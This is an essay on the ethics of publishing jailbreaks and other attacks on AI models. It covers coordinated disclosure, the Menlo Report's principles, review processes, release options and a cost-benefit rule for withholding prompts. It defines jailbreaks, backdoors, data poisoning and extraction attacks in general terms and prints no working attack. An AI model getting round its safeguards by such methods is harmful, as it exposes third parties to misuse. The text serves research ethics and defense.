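# Ethics review for publishing jailbreaks, red-team methods and other attacks on AI models

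## What an attack paper contains and who reviews it

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or with breaking into a company's network. Many also add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Researchers inside and outside these companies look for ways past the safeguards and often publish what they find. This raises an ethical problem because a published attack can help developers repair a model and also help other people misuse it. No single body decides what researchers may publish. Researchers can consult general principles, such as those of the Menlo Report on ethics in computer security research. Colleagues, university review boards, the affected developers and conference reviewers can object, but they see the work at different stages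 and have very different powers to stop it.

### Kinds of attack

An attack paper is a research paper whose main contribution is a way to attack a model. Most of those discussed here concern jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, adds that the attacker is the model's user, typing into it directly.

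A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, but researchers' criteria differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term when the same added text gets a model to answer many different requests, even in unrelated domains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defenses at the AI company Anthropic, required testers to get detailed answers to eight target questions, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a model with no safeguards. Readers therefore learn little from the word "universal" unless they know how many requests the researchers tried and how good the answers had to be.

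Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it in order to find its flaws. It can turn up other kinds of attack as well:

- In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the data a model learns from and so corrupts its later behavior.
- A backdoor leaves a model behaving normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, at which point the model does what the attacker wants.
- Training-data extraction makes a model reproduce material it learned from, which may include private information.
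- Model extraction, or model stealing, recovers details of a model's design or its parameters.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The harm a published attack can do depends a good deal on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can change its safeguards at any time, for everyone at once. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

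After a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot get them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Companies that built products on the old version inherit its flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible.

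If researchers privately warn the developer of a hosted model, the developer can fix the flaw before the public hears of it. A warning about an open-weight model can improve the next release but cannot fix copies already downloaded. However, a jailbreak for an open-weight model adds less to what a skilled attacker can already do, since they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Many users lack the skill to retrain a model but could use a ready-made prompt.

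The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A team that tested only open-weight models may therefore have findings to report to the developers of closed models.

### What a paper can release

An attack paper can contain the general finding that a model is vulnerable, the class of method, success rates, example prompts, working code, and the harmful outputs the model produced. Whether to publish is a separate question for each of these. The prompts, code, data and outputs that accompany a paper are called its artifacts.

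The general finding has the widest audience. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that research by Gleave, head of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A regulator, or a business choosing a supplier, can act on that finding without knowing how the jailbreaks work. An attacker learns that the effort may be worthwhile and, if the paper names the weak models, which one to try first.

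Naming the class of method gives both developers and attackers more to work with. A developer can test for variants and build a defense against all of them; Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to techniques that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. A skilled attacker can build a new attack from the same description. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because providers patch exact attacks that circulate widely. The underlying method remains usable. On a hosted model, a description of the method may therefore stay useful to attackers longer than the prompt itself, even though it looks less harmful to release.

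Success rates let developers compare defenses and check whether an update helped. Attackers can also use them to see which method is worth trying, though not to learn how to carry it out. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), which describes a system that generates jailbreaks automatically, reports overall success rates and how efficiently the system searched. It leaves out the specific harmful requests, the prompts that worked and the models' replies.

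Anyone can paste in a working prompt without any skill, for as long as it works. The prompt also gives defenders an exact test case and lets a second team confirm the result. The severity scale proposed by CNAS rates a jailbreak as more serious the more people can obtain or reproduce it, and an openly published prompt rates higher than an openly published technique.

Code that generates attacks stays useful longer than any single prompt, because developers can rerun it against each new version of a model and attackers can rerun it after a developer patches earlier prompts. Papers differ in how they release such code. *Babel* (2026) restricts its code release during disclosure to developers, while *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) promises to release its code.

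If a harmful output contains a workable recipe, anyone who reads it in the paper has the recipe, even after the model is patched. Some experts need to see such outputs to judge whether the model gave real help or confident nonsense, but few other people do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more openness about jailbreaks in general, accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Timm and colleagues redacted details of successful jailbreaks from their public report, gave AI companies the full version beforehand, and let government bodies, developers and established security researchers apply for it.

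### From idea to publication

Suppose a doctoral student and two colleagues suspect that a certain kind of request gets past a hosted chatbot's safeguards. They are the first people who can object to the study. They can drop it, narrow it, or decide that breaking the chatbot's terms of use is not worth the risk. USENIX, whose Security Symposium is a major academic conference on computer security, reminds authors in its 2026 call for papers that the right decision can be to abandon a study, or to finish it and leave it unpublished. It also wants the most junior members of a team to be free to make the decisions that are right for them, which is a concern when a student's thesis depends on the result.

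Institutional review boards (IRBs), usually based at universities, review research on human subjects. An IRB may examine an attack study before it starts if, for example, volunteers write the attack prompts. If the researchers only test a chatbot themselves, the study may never go to an IRB. USENIX does not accept IRB approval as a substitute for an ethical analysis, because it does not expect IRBs to know security research well.

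Once the tests succeed, the researchers have a developer to tell. In coordinated disclosure, they report the flaw privately and publish after an agreed period, called the embargo. USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait, and it may reject a paper whose authors told nobody before submitting and cannot justify the delay. The developer can dispute the finding, fix the flaw or ask for more time, but it can block publication only if the researchers have agreed to give it that power. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programs for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction bar participants from disclosing findings without the company's consent. Otherwise, researchers can submit a paper before the flaw is fixed. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026)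 disclosed its findings to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026, and was submitted while that process was still under way.

Conference reviewers assess the paper next. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) criticized journals for usually judging work purely on its scientific merit. USENIX now asks reviewers to evaluate the ethics of every submission. Authors must attach an appendix of up to one page, normally a stakeholder analysis that lists everyone the research or its publication may affect, with the harms, benefits and mitigations for each. A second appendix must say where reviewers can find the artifacts. Authors may withhold artifacts that attackers could use before defenses are in place, but they must explain the decision.

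Reviewers work largely from what authors tell them. On one conference checklist, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* answered "NA" and announced the release of the attack's code in the justification. The checklist item mentions data and models but not code, so "NA" is arguably correct if the item is read literally. But under the checklist's guidelines, "NA" means that the paper poses no such risks.

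Some conferences also have a research ethics committee, which examines submissions that reviewers have flagged for ethical concerns. The committee can advise against acceptance or ask for changes to the text. But the experiments are over by the time it meets, so it cannot undo a test on a live system, and the paper may already be public.

### The preprint route

A preprint is a paper that its authors put online themselves, before peer review or without it. USENIX allows authors to post preprints, give talks and publicly disclose flaws while their paper is under review. In the second submission cycle for the 2026 symposium, papers were due on February 5, decisions on May 14 and publication on August 12. If a team posted its preprint on the day of the deadline, the attack would have been public for fourteen weeks before the conference made its decision, and a rejection would not have removed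 the preprint.

Many attack papers never reach a conference. A substantial number appear on preprint archives and need not go through peer review (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, 2025). It is less clear that researchers take less care with preprints. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on the offensive use of language models, found that 68% of the 19 preprints released code or prompts, compared with 40% of the other 35 papers. With so few papers, the difference was not statistically significant, and the preprints did worse on only one of the review's measures.

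Researchers outside universities can miss even more of these reviews. A company team may have no IRB, and when it tests its employer's model, the author and the affected developer are the same organization. An independent researcher may have no colleagues to raise objections and no interest in submitting to a conference. Lent and colleagues compare much of the field to "gray hat" hackers, who enter other people's systems without permission in the hope of improving security. Nobody commissioned the work, and the researchers do not answer directly to the people it affects. Sometimes the developer is responsible for the missing check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that many developers offer outsiders no official way to report a jailbreak.

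*ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, shows how much can then depend on an author's own judgment. The author did not notify the three companies, reasoning that the weaknesses were already widely known. The author also withheld the exact prompts but offered the full artifacts to researchers who asked. These decisions may well have been sensible, but posting a preprint does not require anyone else to agree with them.

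### The case for publishing and the case for restraint

Those who favor publishing argue that attackers may find the same weakness independently, and that developers, users and lawmakers cannot respond to a flaw they have not heard about. *Moral Combat* (2026) concedes that its attack could be misused but defends publication by arguing that openness raises awareness and pushes developers to build better safeguards. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which analyzes a persona-based jailbreak already in circulation, argues more narrowly that the paper should help security researchers more than attackers, because jailbreaks spread freely among enthusiasts but few people outside those circles study them. Lent and colleagues observe that defenders are busy and short of resources, so sharing code helps by saving each of them from rebuilding the same test.

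Those who favor restraint argue that attackers may exploit a flaw before developers can fix it. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. A developer may need longer than that to fix a model, and downloaded copies of an open-weight model may never get the fix. Even when a jailbreak is already public, a paper that explains why it works or automates it adds to what is known, and the *Blind Compliance* team did consider that its analysis might make such jailbreaks more effective. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks, so the people who benefit may not just be hobbyists. *Moral Combat* states a belief that publicity will spur developers to act, but gives no evidence for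 it. Withholding a prompt also leaves researchers free to release it later, whereas a release can't be undone.

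## The Menlo Report's four principles and what they ask of attack research

Security researchers looking for general ethical guidance most often turn to *The Menlo Report* (2012), a set of principles for research on computers and networks. A group of computer scientists, lawyers and officials wrote it with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security.

### Where the report came from

Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, interviewed eleven of the fifteen people named in the Menlo Report and traced it to a series of disputes over network research. In 2007 one team published a way to de-anonymize network data that another team had shared with it, and the team that had shared the data published a rebuke. Other researchers took over botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked, to study spam. Legal scholars warned that some routine data collection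 might break US wiretapping law. Conference reviewers had no agreed rules for such work. One interviewee recalled papers that were technically good enough but that reviewers were nervous about publishing.

The working group began in 2009 and met over sixteen months, usually alongside meetings of a DHS program for sharing network data, which affected who came. One participant remembered about fifty people at the early workshops, roughly forty of them computer scientists. Few ethicists took part, and no social scientists or representatives of the public did. The researchers whose studies had caused the disputes were also absent, and some members thought this led the group to avoid hard questions.

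The group modeled its report on the Belmont Report of 1979, which a US commission wrote after a series of scandals in medical research. In the Tuskegee study, for example, doctors withheld penicillin from poor Black men with syphilis to watch the disease progress. The Belmont Report's three principles were respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Menlo group kept them and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

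The Menlo Report also broadened the range of people the principles protect. A security researcher may study only machines and still harm the people who depend on them. In the report's official companion, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013) therefore proposed asking whether a study could harm humans rather than whether it has human subjects. That test also covers jailbreak studies with no volunteers.

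DHS released a draft of the report for public comment in December 2011. EPIC (2012), a privacy group, urged the department to follow federal privacy law instead of adopting unenforceable principles. DHS said in its *Response to Comments Received for "The Menlo Report"* (2012) that the report was not official policy. According to Finn and Shilton, DHS never finished the process that could have turned it into regulation. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that the department has since archived the report without replacing it. Three of the four leading security conferences linked to the Menlo Report in their 2024 calls for papers.

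The working group finished ten years before ChatGPT appeared, so applying its work to a jailbreak takes some interpretation. For all four principles, researchers start with a stakeholder analysis, as USENIX authors now do. The group's list of stakeholders includes criminals, because researchers have to anticipate what criminals would do with the results.

### Respect for persons

Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part in research, and protecting those who cannot decide. Researchers usually meet this principle by getting informed consent, which means explaining the risks, checking that people understand them and letting people refuse. The Menlo Report extended the principle to people who are not the targets of a study but are affected by it.

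Suppose a team wants to publish a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write convincing fraud messages. The volunteers who wrote the prompts and the assistants who read the outputs can consent. Under *The Menlo Report*, consent for one purpose does not carry over to another, so a volunteer who agreed to a closed experiment has not agreed to have their prompts released in a public dataset. The team cannot ask the people who would receive the fraud messages for consent, because nobody knows who they will be.

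The report does allow for cases where researchers cannot practicably get consent. A review board may waive the requirement if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk to its subjects. Sometimes a service provider can consent for its customers. Neither option helps much with publication. A waiver depends on the study's risk to its subjects, but a paper about a harmless experiment may still cause harm. A chatbot's developer might be able to consent for its own users, but hardly for strangers whom one of those users defrauds. The team can still protect people it cannot consult, for instance by warning the developer, who can act on their behalf.

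The principle also gives a reason to publish. People who rely on a model cannot make an informed choice about it if nobody tells them that its safeguards fail. Training-data extraction raises a more familiar consent problem, because printing someone's extracted details as an example exposes that person a second time.

### Beneficence

Under beneficence, researchers should avoid doing harm, maximize probable benefits and minimize probable harms. The working group wanted researchers to compare harms and benefits systematically for everyone affected, but it did not demand zero risk, which it thought would discourage useful research. It also wanted them to consider how criminals might use the published results. A participant told Finn and Shilton that security differs from medicine in this respect, because criminals read published research and change their behavior in response, which cancer doesn't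 do.

Only benefits to society count against the risks, so a team cannot justify fraud victims' losses by pointing to a publication or a finished thesis. The group also wanted review boards to judge risks in light of those that people already face in ordinary computer use. By that standard, reprinting a jailbreak that thousands of people have already shared adds less risk than releasing a new one.

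Bailey and colleagues reframed the comparison as one between how quickly attackers will exploit a flaw and how quickly defenders will fix it. Let *A(t)* be the share of would-be attackers who have used a jailbreak *t* days after publication, and *D(t)* the share of vulnerable systems fixed by then. Publication is most dangerous when *A* rises long before *D*. For a hosted model, *D* can go from zero to almost one in a day, when the developer changes the safeguards, and an embargo lets this happen before *A* starts to rise. For an open-weight model, *D* rises only as users install a new version or add their own filters, and it may level off far below one. A longer embargo then achieves much less. Researchers will rarely have the data to draw either curve, but they usually know whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

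Bailey and colleagues also wanted a response plan for foreseeable harms and a general plan for unlikely but severe harms. A team whose jailbreak gets a model to help with a biological weapon should know, before sharing the paper with anyone, whom to call if the prompt leaks.

### Justice

Justice concerns who benefits from research and who bears its burdens. The working group applied this principle to the disclosure of security flaws, noting that announcing a flaw can burden developers and, in the short term, help attackers more than it helps developers or users. Bailey and colleagues encouraged wide publication of vulnerability research but warned against publishing at a time or in a level of detail that makes it easier for criminals to harm users.

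The first to benefit from a published jailbreak tend to be people who are already well placed. The researchers get a paper, and the developer gets a free test of its product. Users benefit later, if the safeguards improve. The harm may fall on people who have never used the chatbot, such as a pensioner who loses savings to a scam. It may also fall on a small company that built its service on an open-weight model and doesn't have the staff to replace the model.

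The companion has researchers consider whether there is a fair way to compensate the people who are burdened. A team can pay the assistants who read harmful outputs, but it has no realistic way to compensate the pensioner. That is a reason to withhold a working prompt even when the total benefits of publishing it seem to outweigh the total harms, because a few people could still suffer heavy losses.

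The principle also applies to the choice of target. The working group objected to singling out populations because they are convenient to study. By extension, a team that tests only the cheapest model to access and names it in the title brings one developer bad publicity for a flaw that its competitors may share.

### Respect for law and public interest

Finn and Shilton describe the fourth principle as a compromise. Some members of the group wanted to treat network data as data about human subjects, while others thought existing law already covered it. Under the resulting two-part principle, researchers should comply with the law, and they should be open about their work and accountable for it.

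Compliance extends to contracts and other private agreements. A team testing a hosted model has to consider the terms of use it accepted when it opened its accounts, as well as laws on unauthorized access to computers. Extraction attacks may also involve privacy and copyright law. The group's list of relevant law includes laws on child sexual abuse material, which a team could break if its attack on an image generator produces such material.

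Some terms of use may forbid the test altogether. The working group expected researchers to respect such restrictions but recognized that laws can conflict with each other or with the public interest. In those cases, researchers need an ethical justification and must accept the consequences. In its reply to the public comments, DHS declined to take a position on direct conflicts between law and ethics. The report therefore does not settle whether a team is justified in breaking a developer's ban on adversarial testing.

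Under the Menlo Report, researchers should document their methods, results and ethical reasoning and make them available "responsibly in accordance with balancing risks and benefits". This can allow them to withhold a working prompt, but they still owe readers an account of why they did the study, what risks they saw and what they did about them. Without that account, outsiders can't judge whether withholding the prompt was justified.

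### When the principles conflict

Bailey and colleagues acknowledged that openness can conflict with protecting vulnerable people. Compliance can also conflict with the public interest, for example when a researcher has signed a bounty agreement that forbids disclosure and the company doesn't fix the flaw.

In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) designed dilemmas to show why thoughtful people disagree about such cases. They compared two ways of judging an action. Consequentialists think the right action is the one with the best overall outcome. Deontologists judge an action by duties and rights, and may reject it however good its outcome. The Menlo principles draw on both traditions, with beneficence leaning toward results and respect for persons toward rights.

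In Kohno and colleagues' first dilemma, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant, and nobody can fix it because the manufacturer has gone out of business. Patients still have the implant, and new patients are still getting it. In this scenario, nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and the security field would learn nothing from it. The researchers can only tell everyone or no one, because a warning to doctors alone would eventually leak. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life. If patients heard of the flaw, some would refuse the implant or have it removed, and others would keep it and live in fear.

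The researchers should stay silent if the decision rests on consequences, because disclosure would shorten patients' lives and distress them without preventing any attacks. A rights-based view requires disclosure because patients are entitled to make an informed choice about what is in their bodies, even if most of them would prefer not to know.

The other main dilemmas divide the two approaches in the same way:

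- Thieves post a company's data online, including job applications and the AI model that matched applicants to jobs. The applicants ask for every copy to be deleted. Studying the data could expose bias and help many future applicants, so consequences favor the study. Rights rule it out, because it would use the applicants merely as a means.
- A conference reviewer reads a confidential submission about a serious flaw in their own employer's product. Warning the employer could protect millions of users, but the reviewer promised confidentiality and the employer agreed to that condition. An AI company's employee could face the same choice when reviewing an attack paper.

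Kohno and colleagues also varied the ordinary case of reporting a flaw, in which both approaches normally favor telling the manufacturer first. In one version, the company would sue to block publication and would never fix the flaw, so telling it first would leave users worse off. In another, the company would sue but also start work on a fix at once, which makes the choice harder.

### From the implant to the open-weight model

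An open-weight model resembles the implant in that no one can force a fix onto the copies already in use, and new users keep adopting the flawed version. However, the conclusion in the implant case depended mostly on the stipulation that nobody would exploit the flaw, which cannot be assumed for an open-weight model.

A little notation shows why. Let *p₁* be the probability that someone exploits the flaw if the researchers publish, *p₀* the probability if they don't, and *H* the harm that exploitation would cause. Let *B* be the benefits of publishing, such as a better next release, and *C* the harm that the news itself does, such as alarm. Judged by consequences, the researchers should publish if

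*B* > *C* + (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *H*.

For the implant, *p₁*, *p₀* and *B* are all zero, so *C* is reason enough not to publish. For an open-weight model, *B* can be large, because developers learn from the flaw and users can add their own filters, but publication may also raise the chance of misuse. If attackers would soon have found the jailbreak anyway, *p₁* − *p₀* is small and the case for publishing is strong. If the method is hard to discover and the potential harm is catastrophic, even a small *p₁* − *p₀* can outweigh the benefits.

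The argument from rights also changes. In the implant case, the patients who have a right to know are also the ones who would suffer from knowing. A jailbreak mostly endangers third parties, and a user's right to information does not remove their right not to be harmed. Kohno and colleagues accept that if disclosure led to more attacks on patients, a rights-based analysis would also have to count those patients' rights.

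Researchers with a jailbreak can announce that a model's safeguards fail without publishing the prompt. A business may then spend a lot of money switching to another model, but the switch doesn't require surgery, as replacing an implanted medical device can. The lack of a fix is therefore a good reason to withhold a working attack, but not to hide that the model is vulnerable.

### Criticisms of the framework

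A common complaint is that the report is hard to act on. *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) argues that the report and its companion supply a method but no concrete best practices for particular activities. The companion does offer long lists of questions and twenty case studies, but the questions can be hard to answer. For example, researchers could spend weeks on the one about how quickly attackers and defenders can act without reaching a firm answer.

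The report also reflects the problems of its time. One member of the group told Finn and Shilton that they had probably tried too hard to copy the structure of the Belmont Report, which concerns identifiable people in a study. The harm from a jailbreak is usually diffuse, and the victims are unknown when the paper appears. The companion comes closer to this problem in an invented case about botnet researchers. They publish botnet improvements that no criminal has yet used, and later publish the details of a flaw in a device whose operators ignored repeated messages. Someone who automates jailbreaks faces much the same choices, but Bailey and colleagues left readers to work out what the botnet researchers should have done.

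The Menlo Report's most serious gap is that it does not rank its principles. *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (2023) observes that such frameworks help people notice conflicts between duties but leave them to resolve those conflicts themselves. Kohno and colleagues think researchers need to make the principles concrete and add rules for which one takes priority.

Bailey and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to interpret the terms of research ethics the same way, and offered the framework as a way to make judgments consistent and open to inspection. That is a reasonable defense, because a team and its reviewers can at least find where they disagree if both write down who could be harmed and how likely the harm is. However, few papers name the Menlo Report, and the researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed often relied on instinct and experience instead.

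A fixed ranking of the principles would also cause problems. If respect for persons always came first, the researchers in the implant case would have to frighten patients about an attack that will never happen, and if beneficence did, they would have to withhold information from patients about their own bodies. But without any ranking, two teams that find the same jailbreak can both follow the report conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about whether to publish the prompt.

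## Deciding what to release and what to hold back

Under the Menlo principles, researchers make the final decision. USENIX sets out a four-step stakeholder analysis to help authors decide, and wants them to start it as early in a project as possible.

### The stakeholder analysis step by step

Authors first list everyone the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team. They consider each stakeholder twice, once for the experiments and once for the publication, because the two can affect people differently. When a team tests a jailbreak on a live chatbot, the developer pays for the computing power, and team members may have to read disturbing replies. Publishing the jailbreak may endanger people who have never used the chatbot, possibly years later.

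The second step is to work out the impact on each stakeholder, starting from the four Menlo principles. USENIX counts both tangible harms, such as losing money, and violations of rights without tangible harm. If a team extracts a stranger's private messages from a model and then deletes them, the stranger loses nothing tangible but never agreed to let the team read them.

Authors then describe how they reduced each harm and which harms remain. Finally, they explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they chose to publish it. A team may have good reasons to test whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent but no good reason to publish its reply. If the likely outcomes favor one decision and people's rights favor another, the authors should explain which they followed and why. They should also justify their assumptions about how likely each outcome is.

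USENIX says authors shouldn't pick the decision they want and then look for an argument to support it. They can't rely on precedent either, because the balance of harms and benefits changes as technology does. An author who releases jailbreak prompts because earlier papers did is relying on a judgment made about weaker models. USENIX also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, cause it anyway and then document how other researchers could avoid it.

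*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can help authors with the first step. It defines direct stakeholders as those who take part in the research or interact with it, including volunteers, the people who run or maintain the tested system, people whose data the team uses, and the researchers. Indirect stakeholders have no such contact but still feel the consequences. They may include users of the system, vulnerable groups and later researchers.

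Their worked examples come from their own laboratory. One is a tool that finds flaws in the networking software of small devices. Adversaries could exploit the flaws described in the paper before anyone fixes them, or run the tool on other software to find new ones. Fixing the published flaws would not prevent that second use, just as blocking one jailbreak prompt does not stop a program that generates new ones.

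Davis and colleagues want researchers to identify stakeholders at least twice, when they set a study's goals and again when they plan it in detail. For an attack paper, a third round makes sense after the team has its results, because a team can't know beforehand whether its jailbreak will be universal.

The guide covers who may be affected but not how to weigh one person's harm against another's benefit. Davis and colleagues also worry that ethics rules could deter researchers from studying attacks while criminals and hostile states keep working on them. They want reviewers to consider harms to real stakeholders instead of "overblown hypothetical ones". That is reasonable as a warning against far-fetched objections, but reviewers can't insist on identifiable victims, because the victims of a new jailbreak are hypothetical until someone uses it.

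### Five ways to release an attack

A team that decides to publish still has to choose how much to release, to whom and when. The most cautious option is to announce only the general finding, for example that a universal jailbreak exists and which models it affects. Readers then have to trust the finding without being able to check it.

Redacted examples show what kind of help the model gave but leave out the parts that would let a reader reproduce the attack or use the answer. This stops people who need the exact wording, but a skilled reader may be able to work out what was removed.

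The team can also offer artifacts on request to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Someone has to judge the requests, and any recipient may leak the material. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a similar arrangement for Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news so that researchers could study it. Researchers could at first get the larger versions by emailing the team, which released them publicly several months later.

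Access on request lets outsiders check the result. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observes that some attacks on encryption are very easy to verify because the discoverer can send others the code to run. A few trusted outsiders could confirm a jailbreak in the same way without the public seeing the prompt.

Delaying full release gives developers time to respond before everyone gets the artifacts, but it only protects people until others can reproduce the work. OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same.

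Immediate full release gives every defender and every attacker the material on the same day. It makes most sense when attackers already have the method or when nobody can put the attack to practical use.

Lent and colleagues lean toward releasing code where appropriate, because it saves defenders time and malicious hackers will rebuild the attack anyway. That is true of skilled and determined hackers, but many would-be fraudsters will never rebuild it. If the code is too dangerous to release, Lent and colleagues want authors to consider whether to publish the paper at all.

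### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe developed a more general way to think about what to release. During the GPT-2 debate, they noticed that AI researchers were borrowing arguments from software security without checking whether those arguments applied to AI. They looked only at whether publication would increase or reduce misuse, setting aside the other benefits of open science.

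The decision to publish depends heavily on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. A paper adds less harm if they could discover the same thing themselves or hear of it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that another team will soon publish the same thing, since every team could make it. They suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

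The attacker must also be able to use the knowledge. Publication helps attackers most when they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs for each part of a paper. A new insight helps skilled attackers who would not have thought of it, while code mainly helps less skilled ones, because skilled attackers can write it themselves from the description. A working jailbreak prompt helps almost anyone, because using it only requires typing.

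Defenders, too, may already know what a paper contains. Large technology companies employ many researchers and are often the most likely to have found the problem first. A small firm that runs an open-weight model has more to learn from the paper but fewer people to act on it.

Finally, defenders need a fix that works and that they can distribute widely. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the update to users automatically, which is why publishing software flaws often improves security. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. There is hardly any defense against nuclear weapons, so publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does little to help defenders.

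Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a voice they know.

They were writing about models that generate text and speech, though, not about attacks on models. A jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to a software flaw, while one of an open-weight model is closer to the master-key problem. The case for publishing a working prompt is therefore much stronger for hosted models, if the developer can block the method and not just that one prompt.

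Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging the methods likely to grow out of a paper as well as the paper itself. Attack papers often reassure readers that the method is too unreliable to be useful, but later research may fix that. For example, critics of OpenAI's caution had objected that GPT-2's output was too hard to steer for a disinformation campaign, and later research had already begun to solve that problem.

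Researchers can help defenders by releasing defensive tools instead of the attack, but attackers may be able to use those tools too. When the Grover team used a detector to filter out the fake articles it flagged, the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same, and a public filter for jailbreak prompts would carry a similar risk.

### The objection to security through obscurity

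Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing about a weakness. Lent and colleagues report that the cybersecurity community has largely rejected this approach because secrets are hard to keep, and secrecy creates a false sense of security and conflicts with scientific openness. Critics can make the same objections to a team that keeps a jailbreak prompt private.

How long a withheld jailbreak stays secret depends on how hard it was to find. It may stay secret for only a few weeks if hobbyists could stumble on it, and much longer if finding it took rare expertise or a lot of computing power.

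Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Swire's comparison between publishing a program's code and publishing the location of land mines. Publishing code tends to help defenders, because its flaws are hard to hide and publicity prompts programmers to repair them. An army keeps the location of its mines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders. Outsiders can't change a hosted model's safeguards, so once the developer has a jailbreak prompt, publishing the exact prompt adds few people who can repair the model. Outsiders can still suggest better defenses, but for that they mostly need to understand the method.

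The worry that people will wrongly believe a model is secure is a good reason to announce the general finding, but not to release the prompt. Scientific openness is harder to achieve without releasing it, because other researchers need to see the prompt to test or extend the work. Sharing it on request helps the researchers whom the team approves.

The objection is strongest when a developer relies on secrecy instead of fixing the vulnerability. An embargo avoids this by setting a publication date, though it can't protect open-weight copies that nobody will update.

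### A rule for each further item

These considerations fit into a simple rule. A team should release a further item only if

*B* > *N* × *h* × *T*.

Here *B* is the benefit the item adds to what the team is already releasing. *N* is the number of attackers who would get the item only from the paper, *h* is the harm each would do per month, and *T* is the number of months the attack would keep working.

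*N* excludes attackers who would discover the method themselves, get it from other attackers or rebuild it from items already released. Following Shevlane and Dafoe, it includes those who might have learned it from a rival team's paper.

Suppose a team has found a universal jailbreak that works on three hosted models and one open-weight model. It has warned the developers and will publish the general finding. Now it has to decide about the working prompt. All the numbers that follow are illustrative:

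- For each hosted model, 40 fraudsters would learn the prompt only from the paper. For the open-weight model the number is 20, because some attackers would retrain the model instead.
- Each fraudster would cause losses of $500 a month.
- The hosted models' developers need one month to block the prompt. The open-weight model will stay in use for 24 months, and nobody can fix the existing copies.
- Better testing and defenses make the prompt worth $100,000 to defenders if the team releases it at once, or $90,000 if it waits three months.

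| Models and timing | *N* | *h* | *T* | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hosted models, release at once | 120 | $500 | 1 | $60,000 |
| One open-weight model, release at once | 20 | $500 | 24 | $240,000 |
| Three hosted models, release after three months | 120 | $500 | 0 | $0 |
| One open-weight model, release after three months | 20 | $500 | 21 | $210,000 |

Releasing the prompt at once would do $300,000 of harm for $100,000 of benefit. Waiting three months would remove all the harm through the hosted models but only an eighth of the harm through the open-weight model. Releasing it then would still do $210,000 of harm for $90,000 of benefit, so the team should withhold the prompt.

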